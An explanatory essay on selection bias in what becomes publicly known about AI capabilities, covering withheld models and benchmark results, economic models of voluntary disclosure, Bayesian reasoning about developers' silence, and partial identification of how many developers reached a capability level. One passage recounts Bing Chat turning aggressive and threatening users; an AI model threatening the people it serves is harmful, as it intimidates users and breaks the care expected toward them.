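# Selection bias in which AI systems' capabilities become publicly known

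## How AI capabilities become publicly known

Companies that develop artificial intelligence train more models than they release and run more tests than they report. Outsiders therefore learn about AI capabilities from what developers choose to disclose and what independent testers can measure. This public record of models and results is a sample selected mostly by the developers. If their choices depend on how capable the models turned out to be, the sample will mislead anyone who uses it to judge how far the field has come or which companies are ahead.

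Statisticians call this selection bias, an error that arises when the chance of seeing a case depends on the quantity the observer wants to learn about. Drug trials are a well-documented example. To win approval for a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared as failures, six never appeared, and two appeared only in a pooled article that led with a statistically significant result. The drugs' average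 effect on a standard scale was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files. The gap was twice as wide for twelve older drugs.

Turner and colleagues could measure the bias in their field by comparing published results with the FDA's file, but nobody outside an AI company holds a comparable record, so researchers have to infer the bias in AI. Regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and the problem is circular because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose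 AI requires a description of how a developer uses its model. They add that neither specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose.

### From a training run to the public record

Developers begin training a model with pre-training, in which they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The company's managers decide which training runs to start, and they have no general duty to tell the public about a run that ends badly.

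Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs that produced its released models. The estimate covers one company in one year. The rest of the money paid for experiments, including training runs, but also for basic research and synthetic data (training material that software generates), so not all of it went into unreleased models. Outsiders have no list of what the experimental training runs produced.

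During a training run, engineers save copies of the model at intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, can differ in ability. More versions follow in post-training, when the developer refines the model with worked examples or with rewards for desirable output. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers typically alternate between refining and testing until the results meet the specification. A product name may therefore refer to the last of many scored versions. A version that the developer scored privately, without publishing the result, is a hidden variant. Even the published version can be hard to identify. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), who built a tool for gathering public test results into one record, note in *Evaluation Cards* that the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places.

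Internal testing relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models on the same work. The developer's staff choose both the benchmarks and the test conditions. The same model can get quite different scores under different conditions, because current models often do better on hard mathematics or programming when the tester allows them more computing time per answer. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know how their models performed on internal tests and that much of this information stays undisclosed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public learns about a system's capabilities when the developer offers it to outsiders, or shortly afterwards, but that it is unclear whether systems meant only for internal use go through the same assessment. If they do not, the developer may also be unaware of some of their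 abilities.

Managers then decide whether to train the model further, drop it, use it inside the company or prepare it for customers. A dropped model may leave no public trace, and one used internally may leave very little. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models could spend their whole lifetime inside the company. A developer can also keep a large model internal and release a smaller one trained to imitate its output, a technique called distillation. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to withhold their large base models, because running them is uneconomical and rivals might distill them too, and to sell the cheaper imitations. Customers would then see only the smaller model and could learn little from its scores about how much better the larger one is. Of the 20 participants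 in the study who clearly addressed the matter, half expected companies to keep models capable of doing AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. These are predictions from a small group.

An unreleased model here means a trained model that outside customers cannot use, whether or not they know it exists. The term differs from "internally deployed model", which Charnock and colleagues define by the sensitive work a model does inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure. A model on public sale can therefore also be internally deployed.

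The developer then announces the model, usually in a web page, a paper or a system card, and chooses which results to include. A system card is the developer's document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and it usually appears at release. Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others for reasons related to what the results are. It can make a model look weaker as well as stronger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, describes developers who report results only for models with safeguards already in place, which makes the models appear less dangerous than they might be once someone bypasses the safeguards. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available before 2020, and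 developers have since become more selective.

When a developer releases an AI system, the form of access determines how much outsiders can check. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that are adjusted during training and control how the model behaves. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. They may also be using more than one model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with content processing, web access and a chat interface, as Bengio and colleagues explain. A score obtained through such a product therefore measures the performance of the whole system.

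Large-scale independent testing usually cannot begin until a model is released. Some of the results appear on leaderboards, public tables that rank models by score, but coverage is thinner than the number of leaderboards suggests. Reuel and colleagues gathered roughly 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the groups. Some of that disagreement must come from differences in set-up, which readers often cannot reconstruct because 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. But *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for lightweight daily testing, also notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores on certain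 benchmarks than the models' creators did, as one would expect if creators pick favourable conditions or runs. Test results for unreleased models remain largely inaccessible outside the laboratories, according to Holz in *Who checks what AI can do?*

### A missing model, a missing result, a missing date

The losses along this path differ in kind, and they lead to different mistakes.

Sometimes a whole model is missing from the public record. Several companies released models near GPT-4's level in 2024. If another company had trained a mediocre model that year and dropped it without announcing it, anyone counting entrants from public releases would have missed that company. They would also have missed a company that kept a much stronger model private. Unpublished antidepressant trials are a similar case in medicine, except that the FDA knew about them.

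In other cases the public knows that a model exists but has a wrong or incomplete picture of it. The developer may have run ten benchmarks and published only six, or may know why a product misbehaved and not explain it. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, the web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the fault but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to it.

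The date when a model first reached a capability level can be unknown even when the model and its result are both public. OpenAI wrote in the system card of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and that the company had been testing and improving it since. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023 (*One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, 2023), so the company had a model of roughly this ability about seven months before its customers did. The time between a model's first reaching a level inside the company and its public release is the holding time. Seven months is only an estimate of GPT-4's holding time, because an earlier checkpoint may already have performed as well on a given test, or later refinements may have raised the model to its published score.

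If the public doesn't know when a model finished training, it can get the order of events wrong. Suppose that a rival had finished an equally good model in December 2022 and released it in January. The public record would have shown the rival ahead by two months, even though OpenAI had finished training about four months before the rival. Medicine has this problem too. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* found that negative trial results are published later and less often than positive ones. In AI, by contrast, the strongest models may well be delayed longest, but that depends on the developers' motives.

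### Four meanings of "has reached a level"

A capability level is a stated degree of ability, such as a benchmark score, a contest result or the performance of an earlier model. It is also a capability threshold if reaching it has consequences, such as prestige, a market position or safety duties for the developer. When people say that a company "has reached" a capability level, they may mean that it has trained a model able to perform at that level, seen the model do so in testing, announced the result, or released the model.

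One of GPT-4's best-known results was a score in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar examination. OpenAI had finished, or very nearly finished, training the model by August 2022, and tested it on the examination some time before March 2023. It announced the result and released the model in the same week, so most people had no reason to distinguish the two events. However, the announcement of a result and the release of the model can be months apart. Bengio and colleagues mention an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before release.

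Claims that a developer has trained, tested, announced or released a model at a given capability level need different evidence. Outsiders can check a claim of release by using the model, and if the claim is true, the developer has also trained such a model. But a developer can train a model at that level and never release it, or release only a weaker version. If a developer announces a model without releasing it, outsiders have only the developer's word for what it can do, unless an independent party was given access. A developer may also release a model without testing it on a particular task, and learn from customers that the model can do it. "No released model performs at this level" therefore does not imply "no developer has trained a model at this level", though the first is often quoted as if it were the second.

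A developer that has neither announced nor released a model at a given capability level may have failed to train one. It may also have trained one and not yet tested it, or tested it and kept the result private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. How strongly the developer's silence suggests failure depends on the reporting rate, the probability that a developer that reaches the level says so publicly. Silence is good evidence of failure if nearly every successful developer announces its success, but hardly evidence at all if few do. Outsiders cannot determine the reporting rate from the public record, because the record omits developers that reached the level and said nothing.

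## Why developers publish some results and withhold others

The reporting rate depends on what a developer stands to gain or lose by publishing. Economists have studied this kind of choice since around 1980, mostly for merchants and listed companies. Someone who knows how good something is decides how much to tell people who don't. In the simplest model, almost everyone discloses. Later models relax its assumptions and differ in which results they predict will be withheld.

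### Unraveling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a merchant who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the merchant has counted them. The merchant cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the label gives no number, a sensible buyer concludes the box is empty, since a merchant with even three apples would have written "at least three".

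Suppose that developers' benchmark scores range evenly from 0 to 100 and that at first only developers scoring above 90 publish. The silent developers then average 45, so outsiders assume that any silent developer scored 45. Every developer with a score between 45 and 90 would look better by publishing. Once they publish, the average among the remaining silent developers drops to 22.5, which gives those above 22.5 a reason to publish, and so on down to zero. Economists call this process unraveling.

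The result also holds when scores are unevenly spread. Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Let v be the value that outsiders put on a silent developer. Every developer that scores above v publishes, so the silent ones all score v or below, and their average is below v unless they all score exactly v. If outsiders value silent developers correctly, v must therefore be the lowest possible score.

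Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not falsify it. If the buyer can take in only a few items of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes anything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Readers of an AI announcement could apply the same rule. If they know a developer ran ten benchmarks and published six, they should assume the other four results were no more flattering than the weakest of the six.

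Unraveling requires that outsiders can check a published result, that publishing is free, that everyone knows the developer has a result, and that the developer wants outsiders to think well of its model. Grossman found that under these conditions, a law compelling disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose anyway. If they held in AI, the public record would lack only the very worst results.

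### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has trained a new model or run a particular test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One of his answers was that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. They argued that managers disclose only some of their news because investors cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news.

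A developer with a poor result can therefore hide among developers that have no result. To calculate how many do so, suppose that quality is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and that each developer has a result with probability p. Outsiders value a developer at its published quality or, if it is silent, at the average quality of silent developers. Developers will then publish only results above some cut-off t.

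Two groups are silent. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their average quality is 1/2, because nothing has sorted them. A further share pt have a result below t, and their average quality is t/2. The average over both groups is

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence. If it strictly preferred to publish, developers slightly below it would publish too, and t would not be the cut-off. So t must equal the average above. Multiplying out gives

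pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

and, with s for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

t = s/(1 + s).

The table applies the formula to 100 developers.

| Probability that a result exists (p) | Lower cut-off (t) | Publish | Withhold a result | Have no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

The middle row is easy to check by hand. The 25 developers without a result average 1/2 and the 25 that withhold one average 1/6, so the 50 silent developers average 1/3, which is the cut-off.

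Even slight doubt about whether a developer has a result allows many weak results to be withheld. In this model, when 99 developers in 100 have a result, nine of them withhold it because outsiders can't distinguish them from the one that has none. Withholding is most common when p, the probability that a developer has a result, is 0.75. At lower values of p, fewer developers have anything to hide, while at higher values silence looks more suspicious.

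How well the model fits an AI developer depends on what outsiders know about the developer. They can assume that a large company has run the best-known benchmarks on an AI model it sells, so p is close to 1 and a missing score should look bad. But they may not know whether the same company trained a second AI model that year and abandoned it. Smith points out that the "no result" group can also include managers who have information but cannot prove it, and managers who do not care about the share price. A start-up that cannot afford a credible outside test would belong in that group.

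The cut-off also moves with expectations. Smith shows that when quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of disclosure is the same whatever the average and the spread, because outsiders' opinion of a silent developer shifts along with them. The same holds when all scores within a range are equally likely. For example, if a newcomer's score could be anything from 0 to 100, an established developer's could be anything from 30 to 130, and each has a 0.75 chance of having a result, their cut-offs are about 33 and 63. The newcomer would announce a score of 50 but the established developer would withhold it, so a list of published results could include the newcomer's model and omit an equally good one from the established developer.

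Jung and Kwon noticed that if investors learn bad news from another source, and the manager then releases information showing that things are not as bad as they feared, the manager had evidently been withholding that information. Similarly, an AI developer that answered a poor test score published by a critic with a slightly better one of its own, dated months earlier, would reveal that it had withheld the result.

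### When publishing has a cost

Even if everyone knows that a result exists, publishing it may be expensive. Staff have to document the test, and an outside evaluator may want payment. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) surveys the disclosure literature, including Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a company pays a fixed cost c to disclose. A company whose quality t is exactly at the cut-off gets t − c if it discloses, and the average of all quality below t if it does not. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is t/2. The company at the cut-off does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2 and the cut-off is 2c. A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of results private, a cost of 0.3 keeps the bottom three fifths private, and at 0.5 or more nobody publishes.

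Cost and doubt together raise the cut-off more than either does alone. With p = 0.75, the cut-off is 0.33 without a cost and about 0.44 with a cost of 0.1.

The reliability of the result also matters. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a later model of Verrecchia's in which the cut-off for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a company more. This suggests that developers would be more willing to withhold a result from a noisy benchmark than one from a benchmark that everybody trusts.

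In practice the two explanations for silence are hard to tell apart. Smith suggests that a cost of disclosure is the likelier reason when outsiders know that managers have the information, as with the profits of a company's separate divisions. When outsiders can't tell, as with drug trials that finish at unknown times, Dye's model may fit better. AI developers resemble the first case when they leave a standard score out of an announcement, and the second when they drop an unannounced model. The cost may also be damage to the company's image. Casper and colleagues attribute Microsoft's failure to publish a report on Bing Chat's misbehaviour to the company's public relations interests.

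### Why a developer might hold back a strong result

In all of these models, developers with the weakest results are the first to withhold them. If any developer publishes, the one with the best result does, because it gains the most and faces the same fixed cost as the others. Smith mentions a common criticism that this cost should instead depend on how good the news is. If the cost of publishing rises faster with quality than the reward does, the strongest developers may also withhold their results, which creates an upper cut-off for publication.

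Competition is the most thoroughly studied reason that developers publish some results and withhold others. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* describes a company deciding whether to reveal the size of an innovation that makes its production more efficient. Revealing a large innovation discourages a rival by showing that it faces an efficient competitor, but also helps the rival, which can copy part of what the company reveals. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the rival can copy. A benchmark score reveals less than a description of the training method, so a developer worried about copying has reason to publish the score and keep the method secret. But the score can still help rivals by showing that the result is achievable.

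How much that proof matters depends on what rivals already believe. Smith summarises a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which a company's good news may attract a new competitor. If the competitor was likely to enter anyway, the company has little to lose and discloses. If the competitor was pessimistic about the market, good news could persuade it to enter, so the company may stay silent. By the same logic, an AI developer should be most secretive about an ability that other companies think is years away, and fairly open about one they are all pursuing.

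Safety duties can have a similar effect. A law or a company's own policy may require tighter security, more testing or restricted access once a model reaches a capability threshold. A developer might hold the model back until its safeguards are ready, or because it judges the model too dangerous to release. It might also keep quiet about the result to avoid the duties. The public record looks the same whatever the motive. Smith describes a disclosure model by Wagenhofer, also from 1990, that fits the motive of avoiding duties. In it, another party can take an action that harms the company, and is more likely to do so when the company's news is good. In some equilibria the company discloses only moderate values. The model does not specify the other party, which could be a regulator as well as a rival.

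A developer may also withhold a model because it is expensive to run. If customers would not pay the full price of a large model's answers, the developer may sell a distilled version and keep the original for its own researchers, who may get enough value from it to justify the expense. It may still announce the original's scores, since doing so costs little and impresses investors. A developer that wants to keep its methods secret may instead sell a model without explaining how it works. The upper cut-off for results can therefore differ from the upper cut-off for releases.

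Theory gives more support to the claim that an upper cut-off could exist than to any prediction of where it will lie. Verrecchia and Smith both warn that models of disclosure between rivals are very sensitive to their assumptions, such as whether companies compete on price or quantity, and whether the private information is about demand or costs. Some changes to these assumptions reverse the result from full disclosure to none.

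Withholding at the top also protects weak results, even when every other condition for unraveling holds. Let quality again range evenly from 0 to 1, let everyone know that every developer has a result, and let publishing be free below 0.8. Above 0.8, suppose that the duties are so costly that no developer publishes. Silent developers now include the top fifth, with an average of 0.9, so silence no longer implies a bad result. The lower cut-off t must equal the average quality of all silent developers:

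t = [t × t/2 + 0.2 × 0.9] / [t + 0.2].

The solution is a threshold of about 0.43, below which developers stay silent because outsiders might mistake them for strong developers. Only 37% of results are published, all of them between 0.43 and 0.8. The reporting rate falls steeply near the top of that range, from a third of developers that have reached 0.7 to none of those that have reached 0.8.

### Three ways in which published results come to bunch

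Selection can make published results bunch together even when developers' models differ widely in ability and the companies have no agreement with each other.

Published results can cluster near the minimum quality that developers require for publication if results become rarer above that cut-off. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution and that developers publish only results at least one standard deviation above the average. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the average.) About 16% of results pass the cut-off. About 58% of these are within half a standard deviation above it, compared with 9% of all results. If the cut-off is two standard deviations above the average, about 73% of published results are that close to it.

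This route to crowding just above the cut-off depends on the shape of the quality distribution. If quality were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a cut-off at 0.5 would leave published results spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The route also needs a high cut-off, but Smith proves that the cut-off in Dye's model is always below the average. If quality is normally distributed and p = 0.75, the cut-off is about 0.55 standard deviations below the average, and only 27% of published results fall within half a standard deviation above the cut-off. A fixed cost of publishing can raise the cut-off to one standard deviation above the average, but only if that cost is equivalent to about 1.3 standard deviations of quality, which seems a lot for writing up a test.

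A high cut-off more plausibly comes from a reward that jumps at a capability threshold. The economists' models assume that outsiders' valuation rises smoothly with quality. But an AI system that beats the previous leader may get press coverage and customers, while one that falls slightly short gets neither. Developers would then have little reason to announce anything below the leader's level, and published results would cluster just above it.

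Bunching can also arise because developers stop at a target. Suppose several developers test their models regularly, every model gains 3 points between tests, and each developer ships the first checkpoint to score 100 or more. One developer's scores might run 94, 97, 100 and another's 95, 98, 101. Since the last score before shipping was below 100, the shipped score must be below 103. All the published scores therefore fall between 100 and 103, whatever the models' starting points, even if one developer could have reached 150 by training longer.

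The width of the band is the gain between tests. A developer whose models gain 6 points a month would ship between 100 and 106. Starting from 70, it would reach 100 in five months, while a developer gaining 3 points a month would need ten. Differences in speed therefore show up mostly in release dates and hardly at all in scores, so anyone comparing companies by their published results would see the faster developer as only slightly better on the day of its release. Outsiders cannot calculate the speeds without knowing the month each training run started.

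The example assumes steady progress, exact scores and developers that ship as soon as they can. Real progress is uneven, and a refinement that adds 10 points at once would put a model well past the target. Some developers also release on a schedule, for example before a conference or at the end of a funding round. If they all shipped after six months of training regardless of the score, the published results would be as spread out as the models.

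The remaining route combines a lower and an upper cut-off. In the example with safety duties, developers' results ranged from 0 to 1, but they published only those between 0.43 and 0.8. The cut-offs alone caused this clustering, because quality was evenly spread. The effect is similar with a normal distribution. If developers publish only results between the average and one standard deviation above it, 34% of results appear. Removing the upper cut-off would add the top 16% of results, and 68% of published results would then fall within that band.

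Some developers with a model near the upper cut-off might also change it instead of hiding it. They could end training early, or remove an ability that triggers a duty, and release a model just under the cut-off. Published results would then cluster just below the upper cut-off. A cluster just above a lower cut-off would instead suggest that developers were trying to meet a target or a minimum standard.

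Public models may bunch together because they really are close in ability, since developers buy similar chips, train on similar data and read the same research. Outsiders would need to know something about the models that were never made public to tell whether this or selection explains the bunching.

### Where AI developers depart from the models

The economists' models assume that published claims are true and that outsiders can check them. Grossman contrasts a diamond seller who states a weight, which any jeweller can confirm, with a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A score on a public benchmark is closer to the diamond's weight if anyone can use the model, but a claim about an unreleased model is more like the doctor's, particularly if the developer designed the test.

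Even an accurate score may leave out earlier attempts. Milgrom concedes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". People outside an AI company cannot verify this, because they do not know how many checkpoints its engineers scored or how often they ran the test. Milgrom suggested modelling a buyer who does not know how many pieces of data there are, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, similarly warns that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. If developers could exaggerate freely, those below the lower cut-off would claim to be above it, and published scores might bunch there even if no developer had withheld anything.

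In most of the models, the company also has only one chance to disclose. Developers release AI models repeatedly, and a poor checkpoint today may become a good one in three months. A developer can therefore withhold a weak result without deciding to do so permanently. *Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of information. Before disclosing the first piece, the company has to consider what it may learn and disclose later. Smith cites further work in which a company that expects news to come out soon anyway has a reason to wait. An AI developer that expects an outside laboratory to test its model next month is in a similar position.

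Developers can also delay publishing strong results. Verrecchia notes that the cost of revealing proprietary information may fade with time, which would explain why companies delay news that they will eventually have to release. A developer that fears copying might hold back a strong model until its rivals have caught up, and then publish. In that case the upper cut-off rises from month to month, and the model enters the public record late. Outsiders could easily mistake the delay for slow progress.

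Another difference is that the early models treat investors as the audience. They assume that a manager wants to raise the company's current share price, even if that lowers its later value. Verrecchia calls this assumption the thorniest problem in that early work, but accepts that it makes sense for a company about to issue new shares. It may therefore suit AI developers while they are raising money. But their announcements also reach customers, rivals and regulators, and a developer may want investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless.

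Verrecchia cites studies in which a company's unverifiable claims can become more credible when two audiences react to them differently. If a developer exaggerated its model's hacking skill to impress investors, it could face new safety duties that cost more than the exaggeration earned, so investors have somewhat more reason to believe the claim. Exaggerating a milder skill, such as writing style, doesn't carry this risk.

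Models of voluntary disclosure also underestimate how often managers forecast poor results, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Managers may fear lawsuits if they delay bad news, or want a reputation for being frank. AI developers have comparable reasons to report some weaknesses, since customers will discover many of them within days of a release, but this pressure is much weaker for an AI model that customers will never use.

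## What missing results do to estimates of who has reached a capability level

An outsider trying to work out which developers have reached a capability level has reports from only some of them, which statisticians would call a missing-data problem. The outsider has to assume something about the developers that haven't reported, and the answer can depend more on that assumption than on the reports. Nobody has measured the reporting rate for AI developers, so the rates and counts in the worked examples here are only illustrations.

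### What silence reveals about one developer

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer has reached a capability level, perhaps because of the number of chips it owns. Suppose also that 70% of developers that reach the level announce it, that nobody claims it falsely, and that this developer has announced nothing.

Imagine 100 developers like it. Forty have reached the level, and of these 28 announce it and 12 keep quiet. The other 60 have nothing to announce. That makes 72 silent developers, of which 12, or about 17%, have reached the level. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the probability before the outsider takes account of the silence and r is the reporting rate, the probability afterwards is

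p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

If the reporting rate is only 30%, 28 of the 40 successful developers keep quiet, and the probability that a silent developer has succeeded falls only to 28 in 88, or about 32%. At a reporting rate of 95% it falls to 3%, and at zero it stays at 40%. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a developer lacks the capability when successes are rarely reported. An outsider who has learned from years of chatbot launches that companies announce their successes might assume the same reporting rate for an ability that companies have reason to hide, such as hacking, and could then badly underestimate the chance that a silent company has it.

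The formula assumes that developers below the level have nothing to publish. If they would have published a lower score, a developer's complete silence can even raise the probability that it has high ability. In the earlier example with costly safety duties, developers published only results between 0.43 and 0.8. Developers above 0.8 were 20% of all developers but about 32% of those that published nothing, because all the developers in the middle range had published.

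Missing scores on old benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared Indian models with leading models from elsewhere using only public scores. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model from Sarvam AI, had a reported score of 90.6 on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. None of the four leading models in the comparison, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, had a reported MMLU score. Treating those missing scores as a sign of weakness would put the models in the wrong order, since Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder test, and Sarvam-105B scored 11.2. The strongest models now score so close to the top of MMLU that it hardly separates them, which is probably why their developers no longer report it.

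Agarwal and Jain also examined the twelve organisations that the Indian government's AI programme supports to build models. Sarvam AI published scores across several fields, and one other organisation published a few. Agarwal and Jain count the remaining ten as having no public scores in the eight fields they studied, although their table lists limited results for one of the ten. They note that a score may be missing because the developer did not run the test or the test does not apply to its model, rather than because of failure or secrecy.

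Their conclusion that "benchmark silence is not evidence of capability absence" is too strong as a general rule. A missing result is evidence of failure whenever successful developers are more likely to publish than unsuccessful ones, though it may be very weak evidence. But the warning is sound for a funding agency that might treat a missing score as a low one, especially as some of the ten organisations may not have released a model yet.

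### Counting the developers

Suppose there are twelve developers and five report reaching a level. If the reports are true, at least five and at most twelve have reached it. The economist Charles Manski has studied what can be learned from incomplete data without strong assumptions since the late 1980s, and he gives the general formula in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). The lowest possible share is the share of all cases in which the outsider observes the event. The highest is that share plus the share of cases with missing outcomes. Here the limits are 5/12 and 5/12 + 7/12 = 1. Manski calls this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions limit the answer to a range rather than a single value.

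The two simplest ways to get a single number give the two ends of the range. Treating every silent developer as a failure gives five. Assuming that data are "missing at random", so that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones, gives twelve. Every developer that reported had reached the level, so this assumption implies that all seven silent ones have too. That is clearly implausible for AI announcements, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption is rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation.

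A more careful outsider might divide the number of reports by the reporting rate. Five reports imply about seven successful developers if the rate is 70%, and ten if it is 50%. A rate of 40% implies 12.5, which is more developers than exist, so it would fit five reports only if an unusually large share of the successful developers had happened to report. Outsiders could try to estimate the rate from earlier successes that came to light late, through a leak or a delayed paper. But that estimate would leave out successes that never came to light, so the rate would be too high and the resulting count of developers too low.

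Even if the reporting rate were known to be 70%, seven would only be the best guess for the number of successful developers. Seven successful developers would produce exactly five reports about 32% of the time, compared with about 30% for six and 25% for eight. Manski distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from an identification problem, which does not. If 500 of 1,200 developers reported success, chance would hardly matter, but without a known reporting rate the true number could still be anything from 500 to 1,200. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the same point about worst-case bounds, which improve only if researchers collect better data, such as data with fewer missing cases.

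The number of reports also affects what an outsider should believe about each silent developer. If all twelve developers had a 40% chance of success and a 70% reporting rate, there would be 3.4 reports on average. Five reports suggest that success was more common than that. A 60% chance of success fits them better, and it gives a silent developer about a 31% chance of having reached the level, rather than the 17% calculated earlier. On average, about two of the seven silent developers would then have reached it. Adding the five that reported gives a total of about seven, which matches the estimate found by division.

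Critics usually object that bounds are too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a similar worst-case approach to survey non-response in 1954, later played it down for this reason. The bounds for the Indian data give almost no information. Sarvam AI is the only one of the twelve supported organisations with a public score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and its model scored 78.7. The number of these organisations with a model that could score at least 75 therefore lies anywhere between one and twelve.

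Manski answers that narrowing the range requires stronger assumptions, which make the inference less credible. He calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Starting from the widest range at least shows how much each assumption narrows it. If an outsider learns that two of the seven silent developers in the first example own too few chips to train such a model, the range narrows from 5–12 to 5–10. A reader who doubts the claim about the chips can still use 5–12.

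Comparisons between groups can narrow the range further. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is the same for all three sets of patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. Similarly, if six of the twelve developers work under a law that encourages disclosure, and four of the five reports come from them, at least four of those six have reached the level. If the share is the same in the other group, at least four have reached it there too, and the range becomes 8–12. Doctors' records include deaths, which can lower the top of a range, but AI developers seldom announce that they have failed to reach a level, so the top stays at 12. The assumption of equal shares is also doubtful, because places with different laws also differ in the money and chips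 available.

### When developers report at different rates

Dividing the number of reports by a single reporting rate assumes that all developers are equally likely to report a success. Suppose instead that six large developers each announce 80% of their successes and six small ones announce only 20%, and that four reports come from the large developers and one from a small one. Dividing each group's reports by its own rate gives five successful developers in each group. The public record would show four times as many successes among the large developers, even though the two groups had done equally well.

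Silence then means something different in each group. Probably one of the two silent large developers has reached the level, compared with four of the five silent small ones. An outsider who applied the average rate of 50% to every developer would overestimate how many of the silent large developers have reached the level and underestimate how many of the silent small ones have.

Using the average reporting rate can also make the estimated total wrong. If every small developer had failed and five large ones had succeeded, there would be about four reports. Dividing four by the average rate of 50% gives eight successful developers, three too many. The right average would give more weight to groups in which more developers have succeeded, but those numbers are what the estimate is meant to find.

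Reporting rates probably differ between developers for reasons connected with ability. In Dye's model, described earlier, an established developer withholds a score that a newcomer would announce. A company that sells its models also has more reason to publish than one that builds them for its own use. The reporting rate is also lower for recent successes than for old ones, because some developers that are silent today will report later.

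### False convergence

Missing results can also make developers look closer in ability than they are. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and developers publish only results between 0.5 and 1.5. About 24% of results then appear, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. Anyone judging by those results would think the developers were less than a third as far apart as they are.

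The published standard deviation is small almost entirely because the cut-offs are only one unit apart. Results spread evenly over any interval that wide have a standard deviation of 0.29. If the true standard deviation doubled to 2 with the same cut-offs, the published one would rise only from 0.28 to 0.29. The spread of published results therefore contains almost no information about the true spread.

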